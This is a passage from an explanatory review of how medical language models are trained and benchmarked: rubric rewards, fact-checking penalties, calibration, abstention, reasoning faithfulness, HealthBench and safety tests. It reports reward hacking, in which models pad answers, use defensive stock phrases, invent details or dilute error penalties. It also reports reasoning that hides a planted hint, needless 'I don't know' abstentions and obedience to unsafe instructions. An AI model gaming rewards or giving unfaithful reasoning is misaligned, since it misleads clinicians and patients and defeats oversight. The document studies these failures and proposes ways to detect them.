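An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.44, while a shorter answer with a recall and precision of 0.6 scores 0.60. Adding sentences to meet one more criterion can therefore lower the reward.

The judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit, shared equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences all explain that the pill can cause swelling, each gets a quarter of a point. The judge then sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

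The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with different rewards. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's, without seeing a rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Plus two general criteria: necessary and correct | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
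| Heavier weights on unwanted content | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in recall while making answers much shorter and better liked, with a win rate of 74.1% on HealthBench questions. The two general criteria reward much the same qualities as FORK but had almost no effect, probably because they were two items in a long list and the others still rewarded extra content. The added criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may have worked better because it carried much more weight, between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total.

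FORK still depends on a good rubric. If the rubric for the swollen lip left out urgent care, the sentence telling the person to go to hospital could count as unnecessary, and training would discourage it. Questions need special treatment because "Which medicines do you take?" states no fact that a judge could mark as correct. The high win rates come from a model's judgments, so they don't show that doctors or patients would prefer these answers.

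### Taking points away for wrong content

Most rubric judges answer yes or no, so an answer that gets a point wrong scores the same on that criterion as one that leaves it out. Guessing therefore can't lower a model's score on that criterion. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, then averaged the scores. If the criterion is to say that antihistamines may not help, an answer that doesn't mention them scores 0, and one that promises they will stop the swelling scores −1.

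Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,166 questions, using only criteria that three different language models had each proposed. With the same rubrics, their new scoring method, which subtracts points for errors, raised the result on HealthBench's hardest questions from 32.7 to 36.4. Yes-or-no scoring produced higher rewards during training but a lower average on medical tests, which they see as consistent with reward hacking. Part of the difference in reward, though, comes simply from the points the new method subtracts.

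As the model improved, more questions also gave GRPO no training signal because all eight answers received the same reward. The share of such questions rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% by the third, mostly because all eight answers had full marks. For these ties, the team had a judge compare pairs of answers in both orders and used only the consistent preferences. The HealthBench result rose again, to 39.0.

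Accuracy on an instruction-following test had dropped from 87% to about 44%, but it was 75% with tie-breaking. However, tie-breaking affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 sets of answers, and the team ran each version once, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

Subtracting points for errors does not solve the problem in the opening example, because answer A contains no false statements. This method would give the five positive criteria equal weight, so answer A would score 0.8 on them and answer B would score 0.2. The gain on HealthBench also doesn't show whether the answers became more appropriate, because coverage rose in the Qwen3-4B experiment too.

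### Changing the rubric as the model changes

Baichuan's M2 model became wordy, and it also exploited its rubrics by using defensive stock phrases and inventing details. The rubrics depended only on the question, so they didn't change when the model's behaviour did. For M3, the company kept a core rubric for each question and added criteria that targeted faults in the model's own answers.

*Baichuan-M3* describes a program that searches for high-scoring answers with hidden defects and drafts criteria to penalise those defects. Human experts check the drafts. A criterion enters the rubric only if the model violates it often, and leaves once violations have almost disappeared over several passes through the data. For instance, if M3 began adding a paragraph of general warnings to every answer, a new criterion could penalise that until M3 stopped.

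This is a sensible way to find faults that nobody predicted, and expert review should catch some bad criteria. M3 scored 44.4 on the hardest HealthBench questions, well above M2, but Baichuan changed much else between the two models. In the comparison by Ryu and colleagues, a model trained with an automatic method that added criteria during training still lost to the original model almost 90% of the time. A retired criterion should stay in the test set, since the old behavior may return once training stops penalizing it.

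Rewards for short consultations need a different safeguard, because a model can finish sooner by leaving out questions about medicines or past illnesses. In *Baichuan-M4* (2026), rewards for efficiency, such as using fewer turns, count only once medical quality reaches a threshold. M2's bonus for short answers had a similar condition.

The threshold is only as reliable as the quality score it uses. If the threshold were 0.6 in the opening example, answer A would qualify for the bonus even though it lacks the referral, and answer B would not qualify. A developer should separately require the essential safety steps before rewarding brevity.

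### Signs to watch during a run

The developer can run the first check before training by deleting the referral or other key advice from good answers and scoring them again. If the reward hardly changes, the rubric needs revision. Adding irrelevant medical terms to the same answers shows whether padding raises the reward.

A rising reward during training is an early warning if answers are also quickly getting longer. Average length can miss the problem, so it also helps to record how far into each answer urgent advice first appears. In consultations, the equivalent signs are repeated questions and more turns that add no new information.

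A stronger judge, or preferably a clinician, should regularly check a sample of the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met. If the share rejected in these checks keeps rising, the model is learning the training judge's mistakes. Scoring the inclusion of wanted content separately from the avoidance of unwanted content can reveal problems that don't show in the total. If more answers tie at full marks, the rubric no longer separates good answers from better ones.

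Some tests must not use the training rubric. The developer can compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's, showing each pair in both orders without naming the models, and score the answers on physician-written criteria kept out of training. These tests should start within the first 50 training steps, because Qwen3-4B had lost about 20 points of appropriateness by then. If the results get worse while the reward rises, the developer should return to the last checkpoint that passed and change the reward before training further.

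## Reducing false statements and misplaced confidence

Reward hacking can also make a model less truthful. Once Baichuan's M2 met the common criteria in its rubrics, it gained its last few points by adding rarer clinical details, which made hallucinations more likely.

### Where false statements come from

Suppose a model tells the person with the swollen lip that an antihistamine will bring the swelling down. The model may have learned the false claim that antihistamines work on swelling caused by ACE inhibitors. Or it may answer that question correctly when asked directly, but still write the false sentence in a long reply. Or the sentence may be true of allergic swelling, and the model applied it to the wrong patient because the conversation never established that this person takes an ACE inhibitor.

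The right repair depends on the type of error. If the model has learned something false, it needs better training text or a reference source to consult, because fine-tuning on facts the base model lacks can encourage guessing. If the model has learned enough to avoid a false statement, reinforcement learning can discourage it from making that statement. If a statement is true in general but wrong for a particular patient, the model needs to ask what medicines the patient takes, because a fact-checker would not catch the error.

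### Checking an answer claim by claim

For M3, Baichuan ran a fact-checker alongside the rubric judge during reinforcement learning. It works in three steps:

1. A small model splits the answer into single claims that make sense on their own. "It can also cause a cough" becomes "Lisinopril can cause a cough".
2. A language model with a search tool looks for evidence in guidelines and other medical sources, and keeps searching until it has enough for a verdict.
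3. It labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

GPT-5 was too slow to split text into claims during training, so Baichuan trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The smaller model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, so more than a quarter of such claims were not checked during training.

Running a search for every claim would also take too long, because one training step can produce thousands of them. Baichuan stores each verdict and reuses it when the same claim, or one with nearly the same meaning, comes up again. Stored verdicts eventually covered about 80% of claims.

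A program that compares claims by meaning may treat two different doses as equivalent. If "The usual dose of lisinopril is 10 mg a day" is stored as supported, a claim that the usual dose is 100 mg could receive the same verdict. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges the problem and relies on a later step to correct it by grouping and weighting the claims. But that step also groups claims by similarity of meaning, so it's hard to see how it would separate the two doses. A safer design would compare numbers and units before reusing a verdict.

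### Why a simple penalty fails

If these verdicts are used to subtract the share of false claims from the reward, the model can reduce the penalty without correcting any false claims, which is a form of reward hacking. If two claims out of ten are false, the penalty is 0.20. The model can reduce it to 0.05 by adding 30 true but useless claims, because two out of 40 are then false. It can also avoid the penalty altogether by writing only "Please see a doctor".

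Baichuan's version gives each claim a weight:

fact score = −(total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

Claims with the same meaning count once, so repeating a true statement in other words doesn't dilute the penalty. Baichuan weights each claim by how closely it matches the nearest sentence in the answer, as a rough estimate of how central the claim is. "Drink plenty of water" would get nearly full weight because it matches its own sentence almost perfectly, while a wrong dose inside a long sentence might get less. A model could probably still dilute the penalty with many different trivial facts.

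To discourage timid answers, Baichuan applies the penalty only when the answer already does well on its rubric:

total reward = task score + g × fact score, where g = σ(10 × (task score − 0.85) / 0.2)

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in preference training. At a task score of 0.75, g is below 0.01, so false claims carry almost no penalty. At 0.85, g is 0.5, and at 0.95 it is above 0.99. A short, empty answer gains nothing from being free of errors, because its task score is low. The model therefore learns to give useful answers before it learns to make them accurate.

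As a side effect, the formula can lower an answer's total reward when its task score improves. For example, if two of ten equally weighted claims are false, an answer with a task score of 0.80 receives a total reward of about 0.78. If the task score rises to 0.90 and the false claims stay, the reward drops to about 0.72, so training could favour the less complete answer. When only one claim in 20 is false, the total still rises with the task score, so the problem mainly affects answers with many errors.

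### What the penalty achieved in M3

Baichuan compared M3 with a version trained without the fact-checking reward. The last column of the table is the refuted rate plus half the uncertain rate, which is how Baichuan calculates its headline hallucination rate.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 without the fact-checking reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
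| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The reward cut refuted claims by nearly half and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points, which is a good tradeoff. In a separate experiment, Baichuan tried the simple penalty, which reduced hallucinations by about as much but sharply lowered the model's HealthBench score. With no penalty, the hallucination rate rose to about 8% during training.

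M3's lead over GPT-5.2-High is much less secure. GPT-5.2-High made slightly fewer claims that the checker refuted, and M3 comes out ahead only because it made fewer uncertain ones. If w is the weight of an uncertain claim, M3 has the lower rate when

2.45 + 2.07w < 2.37 + 2.78w

which means w must be above about 0.11. Baichuan's choice of 0.5 is reasonable, since a patient shouldn't act on a claim that nobody can confirm. But someone who cares only about demonstrably false statements would rank GPT-5.2-High first.

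The test also checks answers in nearly the same way as the training did. Baichuan switched to GPT-5 for splitting the answers and ran new searches instead of reusing stored verdicts, which removes some errors. But M3 may have learned to exploit the errors that remain. The comparison favours M3 because OpenAI did not train GPT-5.2-High against this checker.

A rate per claim can also make errors seem rarer than they are. At 2.45%, an answer with 40 claims contains about one refuted claim on average. The rate counts a wrong dose the same as a wrong date, and it excludes omissions.

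Baichuan then probed whether M3's claims matched the knowledge stored in its parameters. Supported claims matched 88.3% of the time. The match rate for refuted claims rose to 44.9% after the fact-checking training. When a refuted claim matches, the model has learned something false and repeated it. The rise therefore suggests that the training mostly removed false statements the model had the knowledge to avoid, and added little new knowledge. Baichuan calls the remaining errors predominantly honest, which is too strong because more than half of the refuted claims still conflicted at least partly with what the model had learned.

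*Baichuan-M4* reports a hallucination rate of 3.3% for the next model but doesn't define the measure or separate refuted from uncertain claims. If the measure is the same as the one used for M3, the rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

Hallucination rates can differ greatly between tests. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted false premises in medical conversations and in questions about case reports, and 60 physicians checked the results. In one conversation, the assistant has already told someone with chest pain and sweating that stress may be the cause, and the person asks how best to rest. Another question asks about a tumour index that doesn't exist. Among six general models from 2025, hallucination rates ranged from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0% for the worst model. These rates are the share of rubric criteria that the answers failed, and some criteria required the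 answer to mention something. They are not comparable with M3's 3.5%, which is a share of claims in answers to ordinary questions. Developers need both kinds of test because patients do ask questions based on false premises.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval can supply knowledge that a fact-checking reward doesn't. M4 searches a collection that includes more than 40 million publications, along with guidelines, case reports and notices from drug regulators. Before searching, it breaks a clinical question into the patient group, treatment, alternative and outcome. Training rewards it for finding relevant, recent and authoritative sources.

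On Baichuan's own test of 657 questions, M4 scored 90 for citation precision, compared with 43.8 to 55.9 for the other models. This score measures whether the citations are accurate and free of padding, not whether the final advice was right for the patient.

A citation lets a clinician check the fact, though the model may still ignore or misread the retrieved passage. Retrieval also can't reveal the pill that the person with the swollen lip didn't mention, so the model can still recommend an antihistamine with an accurate citation.

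### Calibration

Since some false statements will remain, a model should indicate when it may be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The confidence can be a number the model writes or the probability it assigns to its chosen option.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident, but only 45 of those answers, or 75%, are right. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Researchers summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error:

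error = sum over groups of [share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|]

The calibration error here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, all of it from overconfidence in the first group. A low calibration error isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an error of zero, but a doctor can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

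Medical fine-tuning may make models more overconfident. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) provides the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement, comparing UltraMedical with the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks about terms in patient records. When UltraMedical was highly confident, it was right less often than its confidence implied, and Llama was better calibrated. In the task of deciding whether a word was specialist jargon, UltraMedical was wrong and Llama right on 368 items. In 367 of them, UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet", as jargon. The study tested only one pair of models and could not isolate the effect of medical data from the rest of UltraMedical's training, and recognising jargon is very different from diagnosing a patient.

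Models that answer questions about medical images show a similar pattern. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 44.3% for a medical model and 27.7% for a general one. The medical model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two models were built on different base models, so medical training may not be the cause of the difference.

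General models also vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 got 82% to 84% right and was slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident.

Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident wrong answer costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that such training hurt calibration on general tasks, and they repaired it by having the model state its confidence and scoring that as well:

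reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it outputs a confidence of 90%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it outputs 60%, the average penalty is 0.24, the lowest possible. In general, the average penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. Medical models trained against exam answer keys receive the same 1-or-0 reward, so they probably have the same problem, but Damani and colleagues did not test one.

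Fine-tuning on stated confidence can also help. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini this way on general questions made it better calibrated on new subjects, including medicine, and hardly changed its accuracy.

Correcting a model's stated confidence afterwards is cheaper than changing the model. The developer collects questions with known answers, records how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. For medical image questions with open answers, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that this lowered the average calibration error from 0.419 to 0.042, while the improved prompts it tested lowered it to 0.356 at best. A curve fitted to exam questions may be wrong for patients'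 own messages. A steadily rising curve also doesn't change which answers the model is most confident about.

A model's confidence should also change as new facts emerge during a consultation. If it gives an allergy an 80% probability, that figure should fall sharply when the patient mentions a new blood pressure pill. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested confidence estimates over several rounds of consultation and found that existing methods were unstable on medical data.

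### Declining to answer

A model should abstain, meaning decline to give a diagnosis, when its confidence is too low. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with four versions of medical exam questions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. Adding the option made models more uncertain and more likely to abstain. Removing the fact had a much smaller effect, although it should have been the better reason to abstain. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

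Human annotators then judged a sample of the questions with missing facts. They thought abstaining was right in 77.6% of cases, but the model abstained in only 13.2% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. However, random abstentions would have been right about 78% of the time, so the results give no evidence that the model recognises when facts are missing. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions with only 7 abstentions, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

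Developers can train models to abstain, but they have to check what the models learn. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, the model chose "I don't know" and said the question lacked context. The paper counts this as correct abstention. But the question has a definite answer, and the model lacked the knowledge to give it. A doctor who read the model's explanation would look for more context instead of looking up the answer.

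Abstaining is seldom enough when the user is a patient. "I can't tell what is causing this" is an honest reply to the person with the swollen lip, but it doesn't help them. A test of abstention for a public chatbot should therefore also score the questions or advice that follow.

### Whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a doctor may use it to decide whether to trust the advice. That only works if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A rubric can't measure faithfulness because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it. To measure it, a tester has to change something and observe the effect.

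*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) removed steps one at a time from three commercial models' reasoning on 100 exam questions. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the answers didn't depend on the stated reasoning, because a sound argument with several independent reasons would still hold without one of them.

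When the same study added a hint that named a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor who includes a mistaken guess in the prompt could therefore receive a convincing medical argument for it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn against treating every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithful reasoning. On general tasks, many of the same explanations passed other tests of faithfulness, and models mentioned hints far more often when they had more room to write. But lack of room doesn't explain the difference between the commercial models, because Claude, the one that Afolabi and colleagues limited to 300 tokens, mentioned the hints most.

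The largest of these studies, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), includes medical models. Xu, Gao and colleagues edited exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a finding or altering the severity. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and recommended the same drug.

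Medical training had no consistent effect on the rate, which was 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 68% for the medical model Med42-8B, 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 89% for OpenBioLLM-8B. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly and changed its answers often, so its low rate doesn't indicate careful reasoning.

The 72.9% probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Good reasoning can also leave out an age that doesn't matter. But Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the written reasoning didn't change accuracy, and that asking for reasoning didn't make the models more accurate. These two results suggest that the models often reached an answer without relying on the text they wrote.

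A more demanding version of this test uses edits that should change the advice. For example, one message describes a swollen lip, and a second adds that the person started lisinopril two weeks ago. The answer to the second message should be more urgent, and its reasoning should mention the drug. If the advice changes but the reasoning never mentions lisinopril, a clinician can't use that reasoning to check the advice. The model also fails the test if its reasoning identifies the danger from the drug but its advice stays the same.

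## Testing a medical model on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a medical model, and a hospital choosing between models often has little other evidence. The scores are easy to misread because the ranking of two models can change from one medical benchmark to another.

### What an exam score leaves out

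The best-known medical benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph and offers several answers. For the person with the swollen lip, the paragraph would name lisinopril, so the model wouldn't have to find out that the patient takes it. Models do much worse when facts are missing or when they have to question a patient to get them.

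The answer options also raise scores. A model that knows the answer to half the questions and guesses the rest from five options scores 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 60%, on average. With ten options it would score 55%. Options can also supply an idea the model would not have had, such as "swelling caused by lisinopril", which it then only has to recognise.

Leaked questions are harder to detect. Exam questions and their answers circulate on the web, and models are trained on web text. A model that could answer 70% of a test's questions without memorisation would score 76% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of them. Li and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Med-Llama-3-8B, which reproduced removed answer options more than twice as often as a general model. Holding back recent exams for testing helps only if they are newer than all the training text. Kawakami and colleagues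 tested on exams from 2018 to 2022, which may already have been in Qwen2.5's training text when they began their work.

Some MedQA questions are flawed. Ren and colleagues found many that refer to a picture the model isn't given, and they cite Google's Med-Gemini team, which found wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording. A model can match a wrong key only by luck, by making the same mistake or because the key was in its training data, so a near-perfect score is suspicious.

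Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from 1,000 real admissions to test whether gains on exams carry over to hospital data. The model reads a patient's diagnoses and history, then picks from eight options either a drug missing from the prescription list or the procedures the patient had. The table compares four medical models with the general models they were built from.

| General model → medical model | MedQA | MR-Bench |
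|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | 46.2% → 59.7% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → m1-7B | 58.2% → 71.9% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 58.2% → 66.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → UltraMedical | 51.8% → 69.8% | 28.5% → 40.9% |

All four models improved on the exam, MedQA. On the hospital cases in MR-Bench, only UltraMedical improved much, and its base model had started far behind the others. MedGemma 4B became clearly worse on these cases. MR-Bench is also imperfect, because its answer key records what the hospital did, and another drug might have been just as good. Even so, a buyer who saw only the MedQA scores would have expected MedGemma to improve on both benchmarks.

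### HealthBench

In HealthBench, models write free-text replies instead of choosing from answer options. OpenAI made the benchmark with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. Language models generated some of them, and people trying to expose weaknesses in models wrote others. The tested model writes only the next reply in each conversation, so HealthBench can give credit for a good question but can't test how the model would use the patient's answer.

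Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* gives the number of scoring criteria as 48,562, or about ten per conversation. A judge model decides which ones the reply meets, and the score is

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points

The first swollen-lip rubric above gave 10 points for asking about medicines, 6 for naming the symptoms that need an ambulance and 4 for plain language, and deducted 10 for advice to wait at home. HealthBench would score the reply that asked about medicines in plain language 14/20, or 0.70. It would score the reply that named the symptoms in plain language but told the person to wait at home (6 + 4 − 10)/20, or 0. Baichuan's training reward gave the same two replies 0.80 and 0.33, so HealthBench scores and training rewards are not interchangeable, even with identical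 rubrics.

HealthBench also comes in several versions. In OpenAI's results from the time of GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on the full set and 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations. It scored 88.7 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2, 46.2 and 95.7 on the same three versions, in that order. A developer who advertises "89% on HealthBench" may therefore have a model that scores zero on the difficult conversations. The Consensus scores are also so close to the maximum that they barely separate good models from mediocre ones.

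HealthBench's official judge is GPT-4.1. The Decoder reports that it agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other, so it is a fair substitute for one doctor, though doctors disagree quite often. Other judges can give much higher scores. Ren and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 HealthBench items and gave the same answers to two judges. GPT-4.1 scored them 24.7 out of 100, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored them 42.0. This 17-point gap is larger than most differences between competing models, so two HealthBench scores are comparable only if the same judge produced both.

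### HealthBench Professional and the cost of a long answer

OpenAI released a second test, *HealthBench Professional*, in April 2026 for clinicians' questions. It covers advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three wrote and revised each rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026), which sorts health benchmarks by user and task, classes the test mainly as one of reasoning for healthcare professionals, so a high score is little evidence of how a chatbot responds to a frightened patient.

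The scores look low because OpenAI chose difficult cases. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's) reports that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and that about a third of the examples come from physicians probing for weaknesses. At release, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Part of that gap probably comes from the rubrics, which reward writing out points that a doctor answering a colleague would take for granted.

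Longer answers meet more criteria, as the experiments on reward hacking showed. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

With c at 0.0000294, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by about 1.5 points out of 100. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from November 2026, applies the same formula to HealthBench Hard with a larger c, so 500 extra characters lower the score by 3.9 points. The table gives its results for models answering without extended reasoning. The unadjusted scores are approximate because they were worked back from the rounded answer lengths.

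| Test and model | Average length | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B | 4,100 | 42 | 25.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6-sol | 1,700 | 39 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench Professional, KMed-31B | 4,400 | 50 | 43.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6-sol | 3,100 | 62 | 59.1 |

KMed-31B was ahead of GPT-5.6-sol on the hard questions before the adjustment but 16 points behind it afterwards. It also fell behind Claude Opus 5, which had adjusted scores of 32.0 on HealthBench Hard and 57.8 on HealthBench Professional.

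The adjustment is crude because it lowers the score equally for 500 characters of padding and 500 characters on when to call an ambulance. Applied this way, it also raises the scores of answers under 2,000 characters, so a blank reply would score nearly 16 on HealthBench Hard. It is still better than ignoring length, and a careful developer should publish the adjusted and unadjusted scores along with the average length.

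### ScanBench and the checklist

ScanBench, which Baichuan built and introduced in *Baichuan-M3*, tests whole consultations. It has 303 cases from 12 hospital departments. In each case, the model questions a simulated patient, chooses tests from 38 categories, and then gives a diagnosis. For the questioning stage, GPT-4.1 checks how much of a list of important points the model covered. The lists have 8,857 items in all, about 29 per case, and Baichuan marks roughly half of them as critical for the diagnosis or for ruling out danger.

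M3 scored 74.9 on questioning, 12.4 points above GPT-5.2-High and more than 20 above a group of hospital physicians with at least five years' experience. On the danger-sign part of that score, M3 got 75.8 and the physicians got 40.1.

The checklist score rewards asking more questions, so M3's result doesn't show that it takes a better history than a doctor. A good doctor who saw the swollen lip might ask about new medicines, breathing and the tongue, then rightly send the person to hospital at once, having covered perhaps five of the 29 items, or 17%. Baichuan's own graphs show M3's score on follow-up questions rising as the conversation goes on. The benchmark also follows much the same sequence of questioning, tests and diagnosis that Baichuan used to train M3, and rival models had not been trained on it in that form.

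ScanBench is still useful for showing which questions a model omits, since a model that covers only 30% of the critical items has a problem regardless of who wrote the list. Its results by department are much weaker evidence, because only six cases come from rheumatology and two from geriatrics.

### Tests that look for harm

The Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark scores safety separately from usefulness. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2,069 open-ended questions, which 32 specialists revised. Seventeen measures cover dangers, such as fatal drug interactions or a missed suicide risk, and 13 cover the quality of care. Each measure has a weight from 1 to 5, with the highest weights for the most dangerous mistakes.

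On one benchmark, six models from 2025 averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and they did 13.3% worse on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, led the second-best model by 15.3% overall and by 19.8% on safety. But Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, is the first affiliation listed on the benchmark's paper, and its online repository hosts the benchmark's data.

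Wang and colleagues checked that lead. It shrank to about 10% when translators put 210 questions into English. On HealthBench Consensus, which Medlinker did not build, MedGPT scored 90.2% and DeepSeek-R1 89.3%. Wang and colleagues took this as confirmation because the order stayed the same. A one-point lead is much weaker support than they suggest, although scores on that benchmark are so high that a real difference could be hard to see.

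DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers and was also one of the models being tested. Replacing it with three other judges left the ranking almost unchanged but shifted scores by about 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. MedGPT's lead is therefore probably not due to the choice of judge, but its safety score of 0.91 depends partly on that choice. Doctors weren't a reliable standard either. Agreement among oncologists was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between DeepSeek-R1 and the oncologists was 0.42.

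*First, Do NOHARM*, a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers, tested 31 models on 100 real primary care consultations, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. These counts are easier to act on than an average score because a clinic can ask whether it would accept a colleague with that record. One case can contain several errors, so the counts are not the share of patients at risk.

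*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai study of whether models obey unsafe instructions. Twenty models with downloadable weights chose between safe and potentially harmful actions in 601 prepared cases, and they made the harmful choice 16.6% of the time. With a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else when it conflicted with safety, the rate was 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

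Reminders have worked less well in other tests. They gave limited and inconsistent gains in a University of Virginia study described below, and a reminder to be responsible barely helped the worst models in the simulated hospital room. The Mount Sinai reminder may have done better because it gave the model an alternative to obeying. It takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying, but one harmful choice in ten is still far too many for a system that acts on its own.

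### Emergency triage and differences between patient groups

In triage, a nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care, usually on a scale from 1 (immediate) to 5. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of predicting this level on 1,000 hospital records. BioBERT, an older, smaller language model trained on such records, matched the nurse's level for 67.9% of patients. GPT-4o matched it for 67.8% when the prompt included 40 similar past cases. Although their accuracy was almost the same, BioBERT rated 18.8% of patients as less urgent than the nurse had, compared with 14.3% for GPT-4o. In an emergency department, underrating urgency is more dangerous than overrating it. The nurses may also have made mistakes, so the models may have been right in some of these cases.

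Lee and colleagues then changed only the patient's recorded sex and race. They made 12 versions of each case, 2,280 in all, and gave them to seven models. GPT-4o-mini rated Native Hawaiian women at 2.38 on average and White men at 3.05, a difference of two thirds of a level for identical symptoms. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet also gave higher priority to some minority groups. This is the reverse of the usual inequality in healthcare. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused it, but they did not test that.

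Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini had no significant difference by sex, race or the combination of the two, although the paper concludes that every model showed a significant bias. Asking the other models to reason step by step reduced the differences in most cases. All of these models are now old, so the method is more useful to a developer today than the ranking.

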